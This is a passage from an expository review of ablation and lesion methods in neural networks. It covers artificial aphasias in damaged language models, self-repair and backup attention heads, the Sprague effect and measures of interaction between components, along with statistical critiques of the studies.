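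Plaut and Shallice assume that damage can affect the direct pathway and the clean-up loop independently, so in that sense the network has two separable parts. But the network uses both parts to read every word. The parts perform different computations, which abstract and concrete words need to different degrees. An observer who saw only the scores would probably mislabel the two parts as "abstract words" and "concrete words".

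That risk remains however researchers define "module". The scores show which tasks the damage impairs, but experimenters choose those tasks using their own categories, which may not match how the network divides its work.

### Aphasia tests for language models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) applied the same methods to language models. They damaged five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They then scored the models' answers for 21 symptoms adapted from a clinical test for aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage.

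Each lesion affected one weight matrix in one layer. An attention layer has four such matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves. The MLPs in these models have three, called gate, up and down. Roll and colleagues set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a matrix's weights to zero, gave the damaged model 20 prompts, and had another language model identify the symptoms in its answers. In all, they scored 112,426 answers.

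At least one symptom appeared in similar shares of answers after MLP damage (59.4%) and attention damage (56.8%), but the mix of symptoms differed. MLP damage led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and answers that wandered off topic. Roll and colleagues associate attention damage with problems of fluency and sound structure, but in their data false starts, a fluency symptom, were about one percentage point more common after MLP damage.

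The distance between the two profiles, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in symptom rates, was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. A difference of 0.8 points on every one of the 21 symptoms would give about the same distance. The contrast is therefore statistically reliable but small, and it would be very hard to tell from a few answers which kind of matrix someone had damaged. Setting whole matrices to zero raised the distance to 8.05 points.

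Some of the symptoms may not have been caused by the damage. The models always chose the most probable next token, with no penalty for repetition, which can make even an intact model repeat itself. Repetition loops were the most common symptom, appearing in 43.4% of the models' answers, compared with 10.9% of the language samples from patients and healthy people. When Roll and colleagues subtracted the symptoms of the intact models, the contrast between MLP and attention damage stayed about the same, so these loops probably don't explain it. But they make the total symptom burden a poor measure of how much harm a lesion did.

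In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and damage to pairs of components produced very few. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, setting 25% of the gate weights to zero caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for the key weights. The gate matrices therefore mattered collectively, even though no single one seemed to. Contribution ratios suggest this could be because each layer's addition to the residual stream may be a smaller part of the total in a bigger model. Self-repair could also explain the result, as could a threshold effect, since an answer either shows a symptom or doesn't.

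### Searching for a deficit

Roll and colleagues damaged every layer of their language models in turn. Speech specialists labelled 255 of the models' answers, and none fitted the rules for a classic aphasia syndrome, while 50 of 306 human samples did. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) instead started with a chosen syndrome and searched for sets of attention heads whose removal would produce it.

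The researchers asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers doing the same tasks, with garbled output from damaged models as a separate class. The search had three possible targets: aphasia of any kind, Broca's aphasia (halting speech with broken grammar) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense).

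The search ablated each head separately and ranked the heads by how much each ablation raised the classifier's probability for the target. It then removed heads together in that order until the probability passed 0.5, and restored any heads it had not needed to remove. This worked in 38 of 42 cases across seven models, two tasks and three targets. Human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the damaged models' answers.

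For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke sets shared a median of 54% of the smaller set's heads, about three times the overlap expected by chance. When removing a head made speech more Broca-like, it usually made speech more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers conclude that the functions are densely entangled.

The overlap may partly come from the method. The classifier's probabilities for its five classes add up to one, so an ablation that makes an answer look less like healthy speech can raise the probabilities for both syndromes. If the two rankings of heads are nearly the same, the sets taken from the top of each will share many heads.

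The search partly guarantees another of the findings. Restoring a single head while the model read the prompt undid the syndrome for a median of 83% of the heads in a set, which the researchers take as evidence of a circuit whose heads act together. But the last step of the search had discarded every head whose ablation was not needed to produce the syndrome, so the remaining heads would look jointly necessary whatever heads the search started from. And when restoring one head did undo the syndrome, 80% of the resulting answers were garbled and only 13% sounded like healthy speech.

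A successful search proves that there is a set of heads whose removal produces the chosen pattern on the prompt used in the search. It doesn't prove that those heads normally perform the lost function, or that removing a different set wouldn't produce the same pattern. This is like picking the most striking pair from a large group of patients, except that researchers can also create new combinations of damage until one produces the pattern they chose.

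New prompts serve as a retest, and only one of the damaged models' 184 scored answers to them showed the targeted syndrome. The lesions did, however, harm language in general. The median score on 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4.

Another experiment in the same study makes it unlikely that the classifier failed to recognize the syndromes in answers to unfamiliar prompts. The researchers computed the average difference in the residual stream between reading patients' transcripts and reading healthy speakers' transcripts, and added it to intact models as they wrote. On new prompts, the classifier found the targeted syndrome in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for the head ablations in the same models. The syndrome could therefore carry over to new prompts, but the effect of ablating the heads was specific to the prompt used in the search.

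### Matching lesions for severity

If one lesion does more harm than another, a difference in their symptoms may reflect only the amount of damage. Setting the same share of two matrices to zero doesn't solve this, because the matrices may differ in size and importance. Roll and colleagues therefore tried several ways of matching lesions. In one, they paired each MLP lesion with the attention lesion in the same model and layer that produced the most similar number of symptoms. The average symptom profiles of the two groups were 4.60 points apart, so the total number of symptoms does not explain the difference between them.

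They also matched lesions by KL divergence, which here measures how far the damaged model's next-token probabilities are from the intact model's. In 96 matched pairs from two models, the median distance between profiles was 28 points. Each profile came from only about 20 answers, though the result looks far more impressive than 4.60. If those answers were independent, two lesions with identical underlying rates could differ by roughly 27 points on the four most common symptoms alone. Comparing pairs of attention lesions in the same way would show how much of the 28 points is noise.

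*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026), which tested whether ablation could harm comprehension and production separately in language models, had deeper problems with matching. A model passed the comprehension test if it gave the correct word a higher probability than a rival, and the production test if it wrote the correct word as its first choice. For single-token words, a model can't pass the production test and fail the comprehension test, because its first choice out of the whole vocabulary must also beat the rival. One half of a double dissociation is therefore logically impossible for these words.

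Saldaña Ulloa then turned to graded scores, ablated one head or sublayer at a time, and subtracted the damage to one ability from the damage to the other. If x is the damage to comprehension and y the damage to production, the trouble with this index follows from an identity:

cov(x − y, x + y) = var(x) − var(y)

The difference between the two kinds of damage is uncorrelated with their total only if both vary equally across ablations, and in GPT-2 they didn't. The largest production damage was more than a hundred times the median, and even after one rescaling designed to resist extreme values, one variance was forty times the other. With that ratio, and no other relation between the two kinds of damage, the index would have a correlation of −0.95 with total damage. The three versions that Saldaña Ulloa tried had correlations between −0.88 and −0.97. They measured how badly an ablation broke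 the model, so the most destructive ablations were labelled "selective".

Replacing each damage score with its rank made the variances equal and removed the correlation. But the difference between two ranks has a fixed maximum, and with several hundred ablation sites, chance alone produced differences as large as 96% of that maximum, so no real effect could stand out.

Saldaña Ulloa next asked whether the two kinds of damage were correlated among ablations of similar severity, as measured by KL divergence. They were, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.48, but this result failed too because the two scores shared a term. If t is the log probability of the correct word, r that of the rival and b that of the model's first choice, the comprehension score is t − r and the production score is t − b. An ablation that lowers t by 2 without changing r or b therefore lowers both scores by 2, which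 looks like coupling between two abilities although only one quantity has changed. Changes in t accounted for 96% of the variance in production damage and 57% of the variance in comprehension damage. With t removed, the correlation fell to 0.13, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim.

Crossing scores would avoid the problem of scale, but they would still be a poor guide to the abilities. Suppose the log probabilities are −1 for the first choice, −2 for the correct word and −4 for the rival, which gives a comprehension score of 2 and a production score of −1. One ablation raises the rival to −2.5, so comprehension falls to 0.5 and production is unchanged. Another raises the first choice to −0.5, so production falls to −1.5 and comprehension is unchanged. The scores cross, and would still cross if the ablations were matched for severity, but the ablations differ only in which wrong word they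 made more probable.

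## When other components compensate, or damage helps

GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" above "John" after Wang and colleagues removed its three name mover heads, so they searched again for heads that directly affected the output. They picked the eight with the most influence and called them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied "John".

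In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the backups took over. On their prompts the average logit gap was 2.57. Removing the name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs, and the gap fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, probably because other components also responded.

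A researcher who ablated heads one at a time could therefore dismiss the backups as well as the name movers, because the backups do little until the name movers are gone. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup in the intact model can match an irrelevant component in its activity, the effect of ablating it alone and the sensitivity of the output to it.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which it should complete with "baseball". They applied resample ablation to one attention layer at a time, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the contributions of the other attention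 layers barely changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Many late MLPs also compensated. They normally lowered the logit of the leading answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

An entire layer is a large thing to remove, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

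self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation usually reduces this to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda calculated this for every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens and found similar results in other model families. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. The model could leave a head's removal almost uncorrected on one token and overcompensate for it on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted how much ablation would hurt performance. A statement such as "the model repairs 60% of this head's effect" may therefore describe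 an average that few tokens come close to.

A component can also look dispensable without any self-repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for components whose outputs add up. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two components' outputs is positive. On one input each component outputs −0.5, so the answer is "no", and on another each outputs 1.5, so the answer is "yes". Copying one component's value from the "yes" input into the "no" input raises the sum from −1 to 1 and flips the answer. Deleting the component only raises the sum to −0.5, so the answer stays "no". Copying makes the component look decisive and deletion makes it look dispensable, although the other component's output is the same in both experiments. The formula correctly gives zero self-repair here, because deletion changes the sum by exactly the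 0.5 that the component had been subtracting.

### Spare capacity and by-products

The backup heads are redundant in the sense defined earlier, or nearly so, because they can do most of the name movers' work when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains that the backup heads normally do less of this work because they attend less to a name once the name movers have copied it. With the name movers removed, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it themselves.

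Reduced erasure can produce similar measurements to compensation, but through a different mechanism. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The head's direct effect was x, so the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. But the pair's whole contribution has disappeared, and no other component has replaced it. The small drop accurately measures the head's net contribution to the output, and the direct effect overstates it.

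The 70% figure that McGrath and colleagues reported includes both components taking over for the ablated layer and components erasing less, so it does not mean that the model had a 70% replacement for each layer. When they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all the response came from MLPs erasing less. On the name task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair by later heads to two heads that suppress names. These heads suppress "Mary" less once the name movers stop promoting it.

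Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this erasing. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in one layer made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. Which neurons did this varied by prompt, and many others made small changes that largely cancelled out.

The final rescaling can produce self-repair even if no head or neuron responds. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, which enlarges everything that is left. If nothing else changes,

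Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

For a logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a ΔDE of −0.5, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale can account for nearly all the self-repair in the earlier example.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They estimate that rescaling contributes roughly 30%, but they give this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the self-repair in another. For the example head, with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, rescaling would contribute 0.15 by the first definition and 0.09 by the second. They describe the 30% figure as a rough indication.

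Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor (once the average logit is set to zero), so it cannot restore a preference that the ablation has removed. It also has little effect on a small logit gap. A 2% increase would add only 0.07 to Wang and colleagues' average gap of 3.56. Gong and colleagues checked this on the name task by keeping the normalization factors fixed, and the backup heads' ablation effects still grew about 80% as much as when the factors could change.

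### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. It is the straight-line response described earlier, which gives a later component's contribution E as

E = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the earlier component's signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the signal is reversed. A component with a negative γ is what they call a counterweight. Removing the signal raises its contribution by the size of γ, without anything switching on. The neuron that subtracts 0.7x is a counterweight with γ = −0.7x. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

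This is good evidence that compensation is usually a fixed response to the signal rather than a mechanism that switches on only after damage. But the definition of a counterweight covers both a component that opposes the answer less and one that supports it more. The backups' combined contribution was already positive before Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, and it tripled afterwards, so the change was not just reduced opposition. A straight line with a negative slope therefore cannot show whether there was spare capacity.

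Ahmad and colleagues checked rescaling in three models and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response. This could still be consistent with Rushing and Nanda's figure, because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing one signal with another, as Ahmad and colleagues did, may not.

Both later studies that tested this found that compensation depends on what the researcher removes, not just how much. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. They then ranked the other heads by how much their ablation effects grew after each removal. The ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time when they removed the real name movers, but when they removed the matched trios it did so only 40% of the time, which is worse than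 chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing blocks from a vision model with equally large disturbances unrelated to what the blocks computed, and also found that compensation depended on the block's content.

### Why models compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups in GPT-2 small came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards robustness to missing parts. McGrath and colleagues later found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. They suggest that training might sometimes break components by accident, which would have an effect similar to dropout's, but they had no direct evidence of this.

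Redundancy may also come from the way networks learn, without any reward for surviving damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a theoretical result that gradient descent, the standard training method, favours symmetric solutions when the data has a hierarchical structure. These solutions spread predictive power over several components, so others can compensate when one is missing.

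Rushing and Nanda favour a more general idea, iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer acts to reduce its remaining error. The first head that can do a job does it and also produces a signal that the job is done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head with the same ability does the job instead.

The backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, even when the model is undamaged. They also started moving names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads respond to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda tripled the output of a head in GPT-2 medium and added it to the head's input, the head's direct effect fell.

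Other heads instead contributed more when they received their own output. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that induction heads and previous-token heads do not benefit from self-repair. And some tasks involve a chain of steps across layers, which a later head can't easily restart. The iterative inference hypothesis can accommodate these cases if only some jobs are iterative, but it is hard to test without a way to identify those jobs in advance.

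Compensation is not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits for the concept of animacy in four models, removed them, and repeated the search on the remaining connections. It found no strong, compact backup circuit in any of the models. The search looked for small sets of connections, so it could have missed a more diffuse backup.

The amount of compensation can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the name task and measured self-repair for one of the name movers. Self-repair grew steadily at first and then changed abruptly, so what is measured in one version of a model may not hold for the next.

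### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also recover when the damage is in the input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs only on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then tested them on new sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. One model still gave the right continuation about half the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted. Fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences raised the level of corruption it could handle this well to 90%.

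To find out where the recovery happened, they ran corrupted sequences and restored clean internal values at chosen positions. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. A few layers later, restoring the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift.

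Garg and Beck also ablated four, six or all eight heads in a single layer. Accuracy stayed close to normal on average, and they concluded that recovery did not depend on any particular set of heads within a layer. But they averaged over layers, which could hide one that mattered. If ablating one layer in ten destroyed the ability and ablating the others had no effect, average accuracy would fall by only a tenth.

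They treat this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it. One important difference is that the redundancy here is in the input. In the sequence 2, 4, 6, ?, 10, a reader can still infer the rule from the remaining numbers. When a researcher removes a head, the input is complete, but full recovery requires another component that can do the head's work.

### When ablation improves performance

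Some ablations improve a model's performance. On the name task, Wang and colleagues found two heads that lowered the logit gap between "Mary" and "John". One of them was head 10.7, in layer 10. Cutting off its direct influence on the output widened the gap, so anyone who studied only this task might conclude that the model would perform better without the head.

McDougall and colleagues studied the same head on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression, and it accounted for 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Overall, the head reduced the model's loss, so a component can hurt performance on one task and still be useful.

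McDougall and colleagues do not know why suppressing heads form. They may form to prevent overconfidence, since a confident mistake raises the training loss a lot, while extra confidence in a correct answer lowers it only a little. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 did turn GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Alternatively, the head might have formed to correct naive copying by earlier layers, with better calibration as a side effect.

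A damage curve can rise even when no component inhibits (reduces the activity of) another, so a rise alone does not establish inhibition. Suppose three heads contribute 2, 1.5 and −1 to a logit gap, for a total of 2.5. Removing the third head raises the gap to 3.5, although that head never affected the other two. The gap rises because the contributions are additive and the removed one is negative.

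Ablating a head can raise performance even when the head is helpful. Rushing and Nanda found that, on some tokens, later components more than made up for an ablated head. The 1% rise that Makou and colleagues reported after removing the name movers might be a small example of this. Zero ablation can also raise the correct logit through rescaling alone, as Rushing and Nanda found for a last-layer head that had supported the right answer.

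Ablating a component that inhibits another does not always raise the gap. The name movers inhibit the backup heads, but removing the name movers lowers the gap slightly because the backups do not fully replace them. A better test for inhibition is to ablate one component and measure the output of the other. The same test applies to heads that seem to suppress a model's refusals.

A suppressing head can also hide the effect of ablating another. McDougall and colleagues found that when they ablated head 10.7, a second suppressing head, 11.10, often did more suppression. So ablating either head alone can understate how much the pair suppresses.

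### The Sprague effect

In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague reported a case in which further brain damage restored a lost ability. He removed a large area of visual cortex from one side of cats' brains, leaving them apparently blind in the opposite half of their visual field. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the gaze, from the other side of the brain. The cats began to turn towards objects in the half of the field they had been ignoring. Cutting the fibres between the two colliculi also restored this ability.

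The usual explanation is that the cortex excites the colliculus on its own side, which offsets inhibition from the other side of the brain. Suppose a colliculus gets an input of 1 directly from the eyes, 2 from the cortex and −2 from inhibition, and works only if the total is above zero. The total is 1 in the intact brain, −1 without the cortex, and 1 again if the inhibition is also removed.

The second lesion showed that cats can turn towards objects without this area of cortex, although the first lesion gave reason to think they needed it. The tissue left after both operations was enough for the task, so something must have been stopping it from working after the first lesion. This is much stronger evidence of inhibition than a rise in a language model's logit gap, which may only reflect the loss of a negative term.

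Sprague had thought that the inhibition came from the opposite colliculus, but the recovery did not identify its source. Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague later traced the effect to fibres that cross between the two sides but start elsewhere, and they restored the cats' orienting with lesions in part of the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure. Removing tissue can also cut fibres that only pass through it. Researchers who ablate a single attention head avoid this particular problem because they can replace its output and leave every other connection in place.

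### Fast and slow compensation

Self-repair in a transformer happens within a single forward pass, without any change to the weights. If the researcher restores the head, the model immediately behaves as before. A brain can also respond quickly to damage, but much of its recovery takes weeks or months. After a stroke, swelling subsides, surviving neurons form new connections, and patients learn other ways to do things. If a patient is tested a year later, the brain has changed since the stroke, and good performance may show only that it could relearn the task.

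The timing of brain damage can matter. Animals often do better when surgeons remove brain tissue in two operations several weeks apart than when they remove the same tissue all at once. Timing has no such effect on self-repair in a fixed network, where ablating two heads gives the same result in either order.

Training a network without a part is closer to slow recovery. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) did this with networks that label positions along DNA. Ablating certain blocks in a trained network reduced accuracy by 0.29, but networks trained without those blocks lost only 0.018. The blocks had been supplying context from the rest of the sequence, and the retrained networks could get most of it through their remaining normalization layers. The ablation showed how much the original network relied on the blocks, which was far more than the task required.

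In Parkinson's disease, damage builds up long before performance visibly falls. The disease kills neurons that supply dopamine to the striatum, a region involved in controlling movement. Estimates vary, but patients have commonly lost between a third and two-thirds of these neurons by the time movement problems appear. The usual explanation is active compensation, in which the surviving neurons release more dopamine and the cells that receive it become more sensitive.

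Some of the delay may not need any adaptation. In 2003 the neuroscientists Bergstrom and Garris proposed, from measurements in rats, that dopamine levels can stay stable passively. The endings of dopamine neurons both release dopamine and take it back up. Suppose there are n endings, each of which releases r units per second and removes kD units per second, where D is the concentration around them. The level is steady when

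nr = nkD, so D = r/k

The number of endings cancels out, so losing half of them leaves the concentration unchanged. This stops working after severe losses, when the surviving endings are too far apart to supply the whole region. Like rescaling in a transformer, this cancellation can hide damage even though no surviving part has changed what it does. Measuring how much dopamine each surviving neuron releases would help separate the two explanations, because passive stability does not require that amount to rise.

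## Ablating components together and in isolation

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers and their backups together. Removing the three name movers alone had lowered the logit gap by 0.28. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects, 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum. Single ablations therefore missed about half of the damage, which appeared only when the heads were removed together.

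### Four scores for two components

To find out how two components A and B depend on each other, a researcher needs four measurements of performance Y. The interaction combines them:

I = Y(both intact) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

If 1 means that the function works and 0 that it fails, the three basic structures give different values:

| Structure | Both | A only | B only | Neither | I |
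|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Additive, equal shares | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The same number comes from adding the losses from removing A and B separately, then subtracting the loss from removing both. A negative interaction therefore means that removing both causes a greater loss than the sum of the separate losses, as with the name movers and their backups.

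The sign of I isn't enough to identify a structure. In the simple model of the Sprague effect given earlier, cats fail to orient only when the cortex is missing and the inhibition is intact. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1, the same as for a chain, although the cause is inhibition. Researchers therefore need to report all four scores.

Components that do harm cause a similar problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured interactions between heads on the Mary-and-John task. Certain heads use information from earlier heads to steer attention away from the repeated name. In all 36 pairs of a steering head and an earlier head, ablating either one made the other less effective, which is the serial pattern. The two heads that suppress names, 10.7 and 11.10, also depended on the steering heads. Ablating one steering head reduced the harm from 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62 and the harm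 from 11.10 from 0.83 to 0.41. This is also serial dependence, but the formula gives it a negative sign because these heads do harm. If two components lower performance by 1 only when both are present, then I = −1, the same value as for two spare parts.

In the same study, the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. These backups seem to add to the name movers' effect rather than substitute for them, so most of the extra damage that Gong and colleagues found probably comes from interactions elsewhere in the group.

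### Synthetic lethality

Geneticists use the same comparison. They call two genes synthetically lethal when a cell survives the deletion of either one but dies if it loses both. Some cancer treatments rely on this. Drugs that block PARP, an enzyme involved in DNA repair, kill many tumour cells that have lost a working BRCA gene, which is needed for another kind of repair. Most healthy cells still have a working BRCA gene and survive.

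*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) describes a close parallel in DNABERT-2, a language model trained on DNA. Ablating two rows of weights together in one of its MLPs raised the loss by 2.04, but the effects of ablating each row alone added up to only 0.03, which leaves an interaction of 2.01. Suppressing both rows by half reduced the interaction to 0.05. It would have been about 0.50 if it were proportional to the product of the amounts removed from the two rows. With a milder ablation, researchers could easily have missed that the effect of removing one row depends on the other.

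Two genes can be synthetically lethal without doing the same job. Suppose a cell needs a chain of reactions to run at 60% of its normal speed or faster, and deleting either gene slows the chain to 70%. The cell survives either deletion alone, but deleting both genes slows the chain to 49% and the cell dies. The interaction is −1 even though both genes act in the same chain.

### The isolation test

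An isolation test ablates all the candidate components except one, to see whether that one is enough. (The experiments in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* include tests of this kind on single induction heads.) With three candidates, combining it with two other ablations separates five possibilities:

| Structure | Remove one | Keep only one | Remove all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
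| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any two are enough | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive, equal shares | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With n candidates, this takes n removals, n isolations and one joint removal, so the cost grows slowly.

Success in an isolation test is stronger evidence than failure. A component that still performs the function when the other candidate components are ablated must be able to do it, given the rest of the network. If a component fails, it may depend on another component that was ablated, or the researcher may have replaced so many earlier outputs that it receives an input no text would produce.

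### Breaking and restoring

Ablation breaks part of a working model, but researchers can also repair part of a failing one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To break a component, a researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces the component's output with its output from the Louvre prompt. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the component's normal output was necessary. To restore it, the researcher runs the Louvre prompt and inserts the component's output from the Colosseum prompt. If the model now answers "Rome", that output was sufficient.

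Both procedures detect only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. A component that encodes that the answer is a place has the same output on both prompts, so swapping that output changes nothing.

In an AND circuit, a later component C responds only if A and B both carry the Colosseum signal. Breaking either one stops C, so breaking them one at a time identifies both. Restoring only one has no effect, because the other still carries the Louvre signal. In an OR circuit, one Colosseum signal is enough, so restoring either component makes C respond. Breaking only one has no effect, because the other still carries the Colosseum signal.

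The effect of breaking A is Y(both) − Y(B only), and the effect of restoring A is Y(A only) − Y(neither). The interaction is the first effect minus the second. It is 1 − 0 = 1 for the AND circuit, 0 − 1 = −1 for the OR circuit, and 0 for an additive pair.

Restoring can also distinguish components that work in sequence from necessary components that work side by side, which look identical under ablation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Ablating the head stops the model from producing "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because the neuron's output, copied from an intact run, already includes the head's contribution. If the two components worked side by side and both were necessary, restoring one would not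 be enough.

For the same reason, "B only" in the interaction formula has to mean that B computes from whatever input it receives once A is ablated. If A feeds B and a researcher pastes in B's clean output, then Y(B only) is 1 instead of 0, and the interaction for a chain falls from +1 to 0.

Chen and colleagues used both procedures to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if they found it only by breaking, OR if they found it only by restoring, and ADDER if they found it both ways. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this was nearly guaranteed, since the OR group consists of connections they had not found by breaking.

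The labels also depend on cut-offs. If breaking selects many more connections than restoring, some ADDER connections will be labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the two numbers similar. On the Mary-and-John task, OR gates received connections almost exclusively from components with the same function, while AND gates usually combined components with different functions. This is the best support for the labels, because the procedure didn't build in that pattern.

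OR gates help explain why circuit searches give inconsistent results. A greedy search keeps only one of two connections into an OR gate, and the search order determines which. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common or rare tokens as input. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by circuits from most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, so finding different circuits is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

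### Floors and changes of scale

A threshold can make additive components look serial or redundant. Suppose two heads add equally to a margin that is 2 in the intact model, and an answer is correct if the margin is above zero:

| Each head adds | Margin with both, one, neither | Accuracy with both, one, neither | I for margin | I for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, −1, −4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 |
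| 1.5 | 2, 0.5, −1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |

The first row shows a floor effect. Any two components look serial if lesioning either one alone reduces performance to its minimum, because the second lesion can't reduce it further. Weaker lesions or a measure with no floor avoid this problem.

Switching from probability to log-probability can even reverse the sign of the interaction. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.9 with both heads, 0.5 with either one and 0.2 with neither. The interaction is +0.1 for probabilities but −0.33 for their natural logarithms. Loftus warned about removable interactions of this kind. Full redundancy survives any increasing change of scale, and so does the opposite extreme, in which removing either component alone does exactly as much harm as removing both. However, a floor also produces that second pattern. For language models, the logit gap is usually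 the best scale, because components add to it almost directly.

An average over prompts can also hide interactions. In the mixed test described earlier, the serial and redundant questions would cancel out. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore reports separate scores for redundancy and synergy (an effect that needs both heads) for each pair of heads. In a ten-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task, pairs of an induction head and a steering head averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. Three heads that had almost no effect when patched alone, including two name movers, contributed through their pairings with other heads.

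### Redundancy among three or more

If any one of A, B and C is enough, removing any two leaves the function intact. Every pairwise test then gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, exactly as it would for three irrelevant components. The three-way interaction uses all eight combinations (the letters show which components are intact):

I₃ = Y(ABC) − Y(AB) − Y(AC) − Y(BC) + Y(A) + Y(B) + Y(C) − Y(none)

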